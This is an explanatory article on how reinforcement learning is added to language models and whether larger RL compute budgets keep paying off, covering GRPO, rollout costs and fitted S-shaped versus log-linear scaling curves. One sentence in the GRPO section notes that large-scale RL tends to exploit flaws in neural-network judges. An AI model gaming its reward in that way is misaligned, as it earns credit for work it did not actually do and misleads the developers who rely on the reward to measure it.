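# Diminishing returns to reinforcement-learning compute and the value of very large RL budgets

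## How reinforcement learning is added to a language model

Developers build a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as maths problems and programming jobs, and the training software adjusts it so that attempts that earned a reward become more likely. Both stages need a great deal of computing power (compute).

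RL used to be a small part of training a language model. Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, went in 18 months from a fairly light process to the main way leading models improve. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) shows an estimate for late 2026 by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which puts post-training and RL at 55% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI.

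How much the next tenfold increase in RL spending improves models matters for competition between developers. If the improvement is small, being rich gives a developer little advantage and poorer ones can stay close behind, but if it is large, the developers that can afford the increase may pull ahead.

### From predicting text to attempting tasks

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, software adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call the result a base model. It has learned a lot of mathematics, code and general knowledge, but its training favoured likely text, whether or not that text was correct.

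Many developers train the base model on worked examples before they start RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that step for one model, R1-Zero, which makes the effect of RL unusually easy to see. During RL, the share of problems that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

### One training step

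R1-Zero's training used the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and many later recipes are variants of it. A training step on a single competition problem with the known answer 204 works as follows.

The model writes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts. They differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and one different token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning. A program then checks the final answer, which the model must put in a fixed place such as a box, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 204 and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward because an automatic check computes it. Nobody grades the reasoning. For a programming task, the check runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for following the required format. It avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because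 it had observed that large-scale RL tends to exploit flaws in such judges.

The training software next compares each rollout with the rest of its group. If r_i is the reward of rollout i, its score, which researchers call the advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts reach 204. The group's average is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores about −0.58. The software then changes the parameters to make the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong rollouts less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same score, including those in wasted or mistaken steps on the way to a right answer. Two safeguards keep the change small. One limits how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's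 probability, and the other penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

In practice a step covers many problems at once. Each step of R1-Zero's training had 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 768 rollouts per step in its standard setting. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, used 384 in one setting and up to 3,072 in another. Each update changes the model slightly, so it has to produce new rollouts for the next step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

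### Why some problems teach nothing

Because the score depends on the group's average, a problem teaches the model something only if some rollouts succeed and others fail. The formula gives these values for a group of 16:

| Correct rollouts | Group average | Score of a correct rollout | Score of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
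| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all 16 rollouts fail, every reward is 0, and when all 16 succeed, every reward is 1. Either way, the average equals each reward, so every difference is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then gives the update no direction, although, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, the group has used its full generation budget.

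How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the problem. If the model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, all 16 attempts in a group have the same outcome about once in 33,000 groups. If the chance is 1%, all 16 fail 85% of the time. Otherwise, the training signal usually comes from one lucky rollout, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes this signal as sparse and noisy. A 99% chance is just as wasteful, because all 16 attempts succeed 85% of the time.

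A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, because more of them become too easy to provide a training signal. Developers respond by filtering problems during training. In the *ZGCM-1* runs, the software discarded uniform groups and sampled replacements. Khatri and colleagues dropped uniform groups from the update and permanently retired any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Both measures raised the level that performance was approaching. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the fraction of problems with no correct rollout and a model's relative test score. This is limited evidence of harm, because a worse model will fail more problems outright whatever the cause of its weakness.

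### Where the compute goes

Generating rollouts takes most of the time in an RL run. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step, and found 49% to 58% in their own tests, which used shorter answers. Rollout length accounts for much of the spread. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens took 84% of RL time for a coding model and 91% for a maths model, and the share passed 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports a share of at least half even for a very small model of 1.5 billion parameters.

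Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic, more than the arithmetic, as the main limit on speed. Rollouts also vary in length, so in a simple set-up the chips that finish early sit idle until the longest rollout ends. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting by letting some chips generate continuously while others updated the model.

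Longer tasks make all this more expensive. Lambert reproduces figures from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout lasted 7 minutes for maths and science and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model went through 249 rounds of acting and reading the result. For tasks without an automatic check, developers must also pay to run other language models as graders, and some pay for systems that monitor the model's reasoning.

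One unit for measuring this compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token, and training on that token takes about another 6 per active parameter. MiniMax reports that its M4, a Chinese model from December 2026, has 66 billion active parameters per token. Generating a rollout of 50,000 tokens would then take about 7 × 10^15 FLOP, and generating a group of 16 rollouts would take about 10^17. Generating the group and training on it would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in total, excluding the extra compute needed to handle long texts.

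A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI training. R1-Zero's reinforcement-learning run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues equate this to 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model.

The same run can look quite different in FLOP and in GPU-hours. By the rule of thumb above, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP when the model trains once on each rollout, but it takes most of the GPU-hours because the chips spend much of that time waiting for memory. GPU-hours are closer to what a developer pays, but they are harder to compare across runs because newer chips do more work per hour. Khatri and colleagues trained a model for 100,000 GPU-hours, the same total as DeepSeek, but on a later generation of Nvidia chips, so the two runs did not necessarily use the same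 amount of computation.

### Logarithmic scales and pass rates

RL budgets range from a few hundred GPU-hours to millions, and charts of them usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second adds ten times as many hours. If performance rises in a straight line on this kind of chart, researchers call the relation log-linear. On an ordinary scale, the same results would form a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens, so the same measurements can look like steady progress in one chart and a slowdown in another.

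The vertical axis usually shows pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. Because a single attempt involves luck, testers average over several attempts. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model try each one 16 times at every test.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and it can rank models in the opposite order from pass@1. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@16 of about 81%, since the chance of failing 16 times in a row is 0.9^16, or about 19%. Another model that always solves 50 of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, so it is better in a single attempt and worse in sixteen. A user benefits from a correct answer among the k attempts only with some way to recognise it. One method that needs no checker is to take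 the most common answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People who say RL has diminishing returns may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Diminishing returns can mean that each equal gain requires a constant multiple of compute. For example, a model might have a pass rate of 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours of RL, 50% after 10,000 and 60% after 100,000. The first ten-point gain takes 9,000 additional hours and the next takes 90,000, so the gain per hour falls by a factor of ten. The model would still keep improving as long as budgets kept multiplying, reaching 70% after a million hours. A developer with ten times a competitor's budget would stay ten points ahead if both budgets grew at the same rate.

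Alternatively, gains may stop at a ceiling. For example, a model might reach 40%, 55% and 60% with the same three budgets but never be able to pass 62%. A million hours would take it to perhaps 61.5%. Ten times the budget would then put the leader 5 points ahead with 100,000 hours against 10,000, but only 1.5 points ahead with a million against 100,000. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with such a ceiling to their training runs.

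The two imagined models both reach 60% after 100,000 GPU-hours, and both improve fastest per hour at the start. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* reports that early training contributes a disproportionate share of the final improvement, which is consistent with either pattern. Only runs long enough for the curves to separate can distinguish them. A ceiling may also be specific to one training method and rise when developers change it. R1-Zero's performance jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. And because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, a curve may flatten when the model can already solve most of the test, even if it is still improving on harder problems that the test doesn't include.

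The remaining meaning is that the same compute would improve the model more if the developer used it another way. Suppose that 10,000 more GPU-hours of RL would raise a pass rate from 50% to 52%, while the same hours of additional pretraining would raise it to 56%. RL is then the worse use of compute, even if its own gains show no sign of slowing. The alternative can also be a different way of running RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 64 rollouts per problem with 5 on school maths problems. The model learned more per training example with 64 rollouts, but for the same number of FLOP, it did better with 5 early in training. The gap narrowed as compute increased, and 64 rollouts eventually matched or overtook 5, so the better choice depended on how much compute the developer meant to use. Such comparisons can inform how a developer divides its compute, but they do not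 show whether a rival with less compute can catch up, because the rival faces the same choice.

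## The S-shaped curve fitted to RL training runs

Only a long and expensive RL run can show directly whether its gains stop at a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tried to tell earlier by fitting an S-shaped curve to the first part of a run and using it to predict the rest. They then kept training to check the prediction. The project took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and other groups now fit the same curve to their own runs.

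### The formula

The curve gives the pass rate R after an amount C of RL compute, which the team counted in GPU-hours:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate before RL starts. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R0 is the most that RL can add. Dividing A − R0 by 1 + (C_mid / C)^B gives the gain so far. Early in the run, C is small, so the divisor is very large and the gain is close to zero. As C grows, the divisor shrinks towards 1 and the pass rate approaches A.

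C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain. When C equals C_mid, the ratio in the brackets is 1, so the divisor is 2 whatever the value of B. B, the steepness, sets how quickly the curve climbs around the midpoint and how soon it nears the ceiling.

Suppose a model solves 20% of its test problems before RL, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches its midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours. RL can add up to 40 percentage points. If B is 2, then after 2,000 GPU-hours C_mid / C is 1/2, its square is 1/4, and the model has made 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%, of the gain. The table compares this with a B of 1.

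| GPU-hours | Share of gain, B = 2 | Pass rate, B = 2 | Share of gain, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 28.0% | 33% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40.0% | 50% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 52.0% | 67% | 46.7% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 56.0% | 75% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 59.6% | 91% | 56.4% |

The run with the lower B is ahead until the midpoint and behind after it. It needs 99,000 hours to make 99% of its gain, while the other run needs about 10,000. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 2^B, which is four if B is 2 and two if B is 1.

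With compute on a logarithmic scale, this is the logistic curve that biologists use for a population growing in a limited habitat. If f is the share of the gain that the model has made so far, a small proportional increase in compute adds an amount proportional to f × (1 − f). That product is small near the start (f = 0) and the end (f = 1) and largest at f = 1/2, so the curve is steepest at its midpoint on this scale.

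### The return on one more GPU-hour

A developer pays by the GPU-hour, and on an ordinary scale the steepest point comes earlier. Writing x for C / C_mid, the share of the gain is x^B / (1 + x^B). Differentiating the formula with respect to C gives the return on a little more compute:

dR/dC = ((A − R0) / C_mid) × B × x^(B − 1) / (1 + x^B)^2

If B is greater than 1, this return first rises and then falls. It peaks where its derivative is zero, at x^B = (B − 1) / (B + 1). For a B of 2, the peak is at 0.58 times the midpoint, when the model has made a quarter of its total gain. If B is 1 or less, the return is highest at the start of RL and falls from there.

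In the example with a B of 2, the rate of improvement peaks at 2.6 percentage points per 100 GPU-hours, after 577 GPU-hours. It falls to 2.0 at the midpoint, 0.64 at 2,000 hours and 0.24 at 3,000. At 10,000 hours it is 0.008, about 330 times lower than at the peak. With a B of 1, the rate starts at 4 points per 100 hours and is still 0.033 at 10,000 hours, four times the rate of the steeper run, because the slower run has more left to gain.

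At high compute, the return falls in proportion to 1 / C^(B + 1). Multiplying compute by ten therefore divides the return by 100 if B is 1 and by 1,000 if B is 2. On a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling, it would divide the return by only ten. The value of a very large budget thus depends heavily on whether an RL run really has a ceiling.

### How the study worked

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a public collection of about 53,000 maths problems. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, so R0 is its pass rate after fine-tuning. A typical run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. Every 100 training steps, the team measured the average pass rate on the 1,000 problems held out of training, and it fitted the curve to these averages.

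The team first tested single design changes in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some early set-ups broke down in longer runs. It then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, tested variations of this recipe for 16,000 GPU-hours each, and finally trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours.

For each run, a program tried every ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, paired each with 100 possible midpoints, and found the best B for every pair. It kept the combination with the smallest squared errors. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rises fast and almost in a straight line then, and it follows the curve only afterwards.

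Leaving out the start also leaves out most of the lower bend of the S. The standard ScaleRL run has a B of 1.92 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, so on the fitted curve the return per GPU-hour peaks at about 1,400 GPU-hours. The measurements in that fit all come later and show returns already falling, so only the formula implies the slow start.

Runs of the same recipe give slightly different results, so the team trained three independent ScaleRL models to measure the variation. Their fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and the team adopted 0.02 as its error margin on A. The team therefore treats two recipes as equal if their ceilings are less than two percentage points apart. Three runs are a small sample for estimating a margin used in so many comparisons.

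### Forecasting the longer runs

For the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. The estimate of the ceiling was also steady. It was 0.645 whether the fit began at 1,500 hours or at 5,000, and 0.655 when the team fitted all 100,000 hours from the very start. (A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, put the ceiling at an implausible 1.0 when fitted to the hours between 1,500 and 50,000.)

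The forecast extended to twice the compute, but little of the run's gain was left to predict. With a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70, the formula puts the run at 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. Since no pass rate can start below zero, the predicted rise was at most about three percentage points, and the margin on the ceiling is two. A somewhat different curve that also flattened out could have passed the same test.

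The team's second large forecast covered a wider range. It was for Llama-4 Scout, a bigger model from Meta that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the run up to 45,000. By the formula, the model went from 90% to 98% of its gain over that stretch, which is still a rise of less than six percentage points in performance.

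The large runs did establish that ScaleRL stays stable for a very long time. By contrast, a run with DeepSeek's GRPO settings became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. The warning sign in such cases was the share of rollouts cut off by the length limit. When this share reached 10% to 15%, performance usually fell and did not recover by itself. In the 8B ScaleRL runs, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

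Unstable runs do not follow the curve. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applies the same formula to most of its RL runs, but uses the best score reached as the ceiling for those that collapsed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on a 14-billion-parameter model at nearly twice the compute they used for fitting. It predicted maths scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably.

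Short runs give less reliable estimates of the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that nobody can identify the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to level off. Khatri and colleagues spent at most 4,000 GPU-hours on testing most single changes, and by that point a standard ScaleRL run has made only about 70% of its gain. A run of that length supplies roughly 15 points for estimating three unknowns, since the first 1,500 GPU-hours are left out and the model is tested only every 100 steps. The ceilings in those early comparisons are therefore much less certain than the 0.645 from the longest run.

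### What raised the ceiling and what changed the speed

One of the largest effects came from computing token probabilities more precisely. The GPUs that generate rollouts and the GPUs that update the model run different software, and small rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities. Because the rollouts come from a slightly older copy of the model, the training software weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy. Rounding errors distort this weight. Khatri and colleagues switched the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, to 32-bit numbers on both sets of GPUs, and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

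The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, also affected the ceiling. Loss functions differ in how they treat a token whose weight has become very large. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops a token in a correct rollout from the update once its weight passes a set limit. CISPO, a loss function from MiniMax, caps the weight and keeps the token. GSPO, from the developers of the Qwen models, computes one weight for the whole rollout. Both CISPO and GSPO reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO. The team chose CISPO because some GSPO runs suddenly collapsed, and on Scout even restarting from an earlier copy of the model did not help.

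DAPO was also very sensitive to the limit. Khatri and colleagues got a ceiling of 0.530 with a limit of 0.26 and 0.480 with a limit of 0.27, a difference of more than twice the error margin. With CISPO, limits of 4, 5 and 8 gave almost the same results. A developer using DAPO could easily mistake the ceiling from a badly chosen limit for the best that RL can do.

Other ceilings rose when the team made the training larger in some respect. The table gives the fitted values for the longer runs. The last column, calculated from the formula, is the compute each run needs to reach 90% of its gain.

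| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | 90% of gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8B model, batch size 768, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 | 9,800 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 39,700 |
| Answers up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| 8 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 | 6,300 |
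| 32 rollouts per problem | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 | 8,500 |
| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8B model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 16,100 |
| Maths and code together, maths test | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 8,500 |
| Maths and code together, code test | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 12,600 |

Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 percentage points, but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to that ceiling. The larger model, Scout, had a ceiling ten points above that of the standard 8B run, and it passed the 8B model's result with one sixth of the RL compute. That comparison leaves out pretraining, which takes more compute for a larger model.

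The number of rollouts per problem seemed to make little difference as long as the total batch size stayed the same. The ceilings for 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, a spread only slightly larger than the error margin. However, *IsoCompute Playbook* finds that the best number of rollouts per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off, so a test at one moderate batch size may miss the effect.

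Some choices mainly changed the speed of the climb. PipelineRL, which generates rollouts continuously and updates the model even in the middle of one, raised B. Three ways of scaling the scores of rollouts gave similar results. Khatri and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about which choices raise the ceiling. Their abstract and conference slides list PipelineRL and retiring easy problems among the choices that affect efficiency, but the body of the paper reports a higher ceiling from retiring problems, and an appendix reports the same for PipelineRL. The formula separates a higher ceiling from a faster climb exactly, but the two are easy to confuse when the curve is fitted to a short run.

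### Removing one choice at a time

The outcome was different when the team started from the finished recipe, ScaleRL, and returned one choice at a time to its older setting, training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. If the earlier results simply added up, undoing the 32-bit change should have lowered the ceiling by about nine percentage points, but it made almost no difference to the 8B model. Going back to DAPO with a well-chosen limit did not noticeably lower the ceiling either. All the variants had similar ceilings, within the error margin of 0.02.

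The remaining differences were in speed. DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, a run would then need 3.5 times the midpoint compute, rather than 3.0 times, to make 90% of its gain. The extra compute would matter in a large run, but a developer willing to train longer could still reach the same pass rate.

According to Khatri and colleagues, the effect disappears because several parts of ScaleRL protect the run against instability in different ways, so when one is missing, the others can make up for it. The 32-bit layer is one of these parts, and it reduces the numerical instability that badly affects losses such as GRPO and DAPO. The early baseline had few such protections and broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Its fitted ceiling was probably low because the run was starting to fail, and much of the apparent rise from 0.52 to 0.61 may have come from preventing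 that failure.

The team still advises keeping every part of the recipe. On Scout, the 32-bit layer improved performance even with the rest of the recipe in place, so a safeguard that looks unnecessary on one model can matter on another. The backward test also suggests a limit to what a better recipe can achieve. Once the 8B model's training was stable, changing the loss function or the numerical precision no longer moved the ceiling much, whereas longer answers, larger batches and a larger model did.

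### The same model under a different recipe

In one of their slides, Khatri and colleagues tell developers that they "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer". This follows from the formula, in which A stays fixed however large C becomes. But the formula describes one model trained on one set of problems with one recipe, and a developer whose run has stopped improving can change any of the three.

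In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 RL steps. Continuing with the old setting of 16 rollouts per problem raised its maths score from 61.7 to 62.0 after 134 hours and barely changed its score on a set of reasoning puzzles. With 512 rollouts per problem, the maths score reached 62.9 in 123 hours and 63.0 in 174. The coding score rose from 52.0 to 54.2, compared with 52.7 under the old setting.

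These gains are small, and the experiment does not isolate their cause. The new recipe used fewer problems per step but produced 65,536 rollouts instead of 8,192, so the benefit could have come from the larger batch. It also used a higher learning rate. Still, the model improved beyond the plateau it had reached with the old recipe. The extra rollouts were worth the compute partly because fewer groups had uniform results, and the share of rollouts usable for training rose from 41% to 62%.

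New problems can have a similar effect. The ScaleRL runs trained the model repeatedly on the same problems, so the fitted ceiling describes what it can learn from those problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) fits the same S-shaped curve to the share of 3,323 theorems that a 7-billion-parameter model had proved at least once. The theorems were written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers then had a copy of the model invent easier, related problems for each unsolved theorem and trained on those too. This raised the fitted ceiling by 7%, and the model eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL had never solved.

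Their results are also evidence against assuming that a ranking of recipes on one task will hold on another. Bailey and colleagues began with CISPO because it had done so well in the ScaleRL study, but it was the worst of the three RL methods they compared. The model soon varied its approach so little that its attempts at a given theorem nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed, which left little to learn from. A simpler method that trained only on correct proofs of the harder problems did best. The two studies used different measures, since one counted single attempts at unseen problems and the other counted any success so far on the training problems, but if CISPO were better in general, it should still have come out ahead.

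A single run can have more than one ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on maths and code together, the code curve had a B of 1.09 and the maths curve a B of 2.05. The model got halfway to its ceiling sooner on code, but needed about 1.5 times as much compute as on maths to make 90% of the gain. Runs with small batches stopped improving on separate benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out Polaris problems was still rising.

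The base model also matters. For very small models of 20 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that the fitted RL ceiling can be predicted from how well the model had learned to predict text. This fits Scout's higher ceiling, but the two models compared differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to size. Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) that the ScaleRL study gives no guidance on which base model to choose. He adds that it relies largely on one set of maths problems, many of which an 8B model can learn to solve just by imitating worked solutions. He thinks the curves are most useful for deciding which recipe to use for a long run.

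That decision depends on the budget. On the fitted curves, the standard run has made 90% of its total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while a run with answers of up to 32,000 tokens has made only 34% of its own. A developer limited to 8,000 GPU-hours should therefore keep the answers short. At 50,000 hours, the run with longer answers is ahead, and the standard run is so close to its ceiling that another 50,000 hours would add less than a quarter of a percentage point.

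## Other fitted curves and how far they extrapolate

The longest ScaleRL runs had almost levelled off when they ended, but most RL runs stop much earlier. On the S-shaped curve, reaching 90% of the total gain takes 9^(1/B) times the compute needed to reach half of it, which is three times as much if B is 2, nine times if B is 1 and 81 times if B is 0.5. Returns per GPU-hour fall throughout this stretch, so developers have good reason to stop or change the recipe. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained chess models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, and only the smallest levelled off within the budget. The larger ones would have needed about ten times as much RL compute per run to do so.

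Many researchers therefore fit a straight line to the part of the curve they have measured, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The line often fits as well as the S-curve, but the two give very different forecasts for large budgets.

### Why a straight line fits an unfinished run

With f again standing for the share of the total gain made so far, the slope of the S-curve against the natural logarithm of compute is:

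dR / d(ln C) = (A − R0) × B × f × (1 − f)

A tenfold increase in compute adds 2.303 to ln C. At the midpoint f is 1/2, so f × (1 − f) is 1/4, and the tangent there rises by 2.303 × 1/4 × B × (A − R0), or about 0.58 × B × (A − R0), for each tenfold increase. The whole tangent line is

R(C) ≈ (R0 + A) / 2 + 0.58 × B × (A − R0) × log10(C / C_mid)

The curve switches from bending upwards to bending downwards at the midpoint, so it is almost straight around there and the tangent stays close to it. Between 27% and 73% of the total gain, the curve and the tangent differ by less than 2% of that gain. This stretch covers a 7.4-fold range of compute if B is 1 and a 2.7-fold range if B is 2.

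The slope depends only on the product of the steepness, B, and the total gain. A run with 40 points to gain and a B of 1 climbs by 23 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, and so does a run with 80 points to gain and a B of 0.5. Researchers could work out the ceiling from the height of the line only if they knew where the midpoint was, and a straight stretch of data doesn't show that. A line has two parameters, while the S-curve has three unknowns even when R0 is known, so many different ceilings fit the same line.

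The table shows two S-curves that both start at 20% before RL. One is the earlier example, with a ceiling of 60%, a B of 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 100%, a B of 0.67 and a midpoint of about 5,200 GPU-hours. The straight line touches both at 1,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33.3% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
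| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 46.7% | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

From 500 to 2,000 hours, the three fits stay within about one percentage point of each other, so ordinary measurement noise can hide the difference. At 100,000 hours, the two S-curves are 31 percentage points apart. The line must eventually fail because it passes 100% at about 400,000 hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* treats its own log-linear fits as local approximations and warns against reading them as evidence of unlimited improvement.

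### Testing both curves on later training

Cheng and colleagues compared the two curves on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained one copy on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After fitting both curves to the first 200 steps, they continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

Up to step 200, the S-curve and the line were often almost identical. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the line, while the run with added code began to level off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. This difference was hard to predict from the earlier data. In the maths-only run, the S-curve had fitted four of the five tests slightly better up to that point, as expected of a formula with an extra parameter, but the line predicted the later scores better.

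The forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for maths. Predicting coding and planning scores was a harder test than the ScaleRL forecasts had faced, because the ScaleRL forecasts were for held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on single benchmarks were also less stable than the average over all five.

The fitted ceilings sometimes depended on how the team measured compute. The table gives the ceilings for the run on maths and code, with compute measured first in GPU-hours and then in training steps.

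| Test | Score after 200 steps | Ceiling, GPU-hours | Ceiling, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 31.4% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.0% |

One fit implied that the model could still gain almost 12 points on LiveCodeBench, while the other implied little more than one point. For the maths-only run, the fitting program put the LiveCodeBench ceiling at 100%, the highest value it allowed, and the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours, although the data ended at around 4,000. Cheng and colleagues caution that such values describe the shape of a fitted curve and do not establish a long-run limit.

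They also derived both formulas from a simplified model in which RL makes successful reasoning strategies more likely. In this model, each formula is an approximation over a limited stretch of training, and its error grows with the square of the stretch's width. This explains why both formulas fit so well, but it is no reason to trust either far beyond the data.

Long runs give steadier estimates of the ceiling. When Bailey and colleagues removed the last 30% of the data from their main theorem-proving run, the fitted ceiling fell by only 1.6%. They still regard the fits as an additional way to compare methods, not a substitute for long runs, because nobody knows the true ceiling. Most forecasts also extend only a short way past the fitted data. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* held back an average of 29% of each run's measurements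 to check its forecasts.

### Log-linear curves from Meta and Microsoft

Two large developers have published log-linear RL curves for their own models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks both rise log-linearly. A second chart covers tasks that the model did not see in training, and Meta describes the gains on these as smooth and predictable. The second chart is better evidence of general improvement, because scores on training tasks can rise partly through memorisation.

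These charts plot scores against training steps, and Meta does not give the compute in absolute terms. A step can take more compute later in a run, because models often learn to write longer answers. In the maths-only run of Cheng and colleagues, the fitted AIME 2024 score rises by 18 points for each tenfold increase in steps but by only 13 for each tenfold increase in GPU-hours. The relation between steps and compute may be less regular for Muse Spark, because Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model's answers grew longer, then shorter, then longer again. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate from the charts how much compute the next ten points would take.

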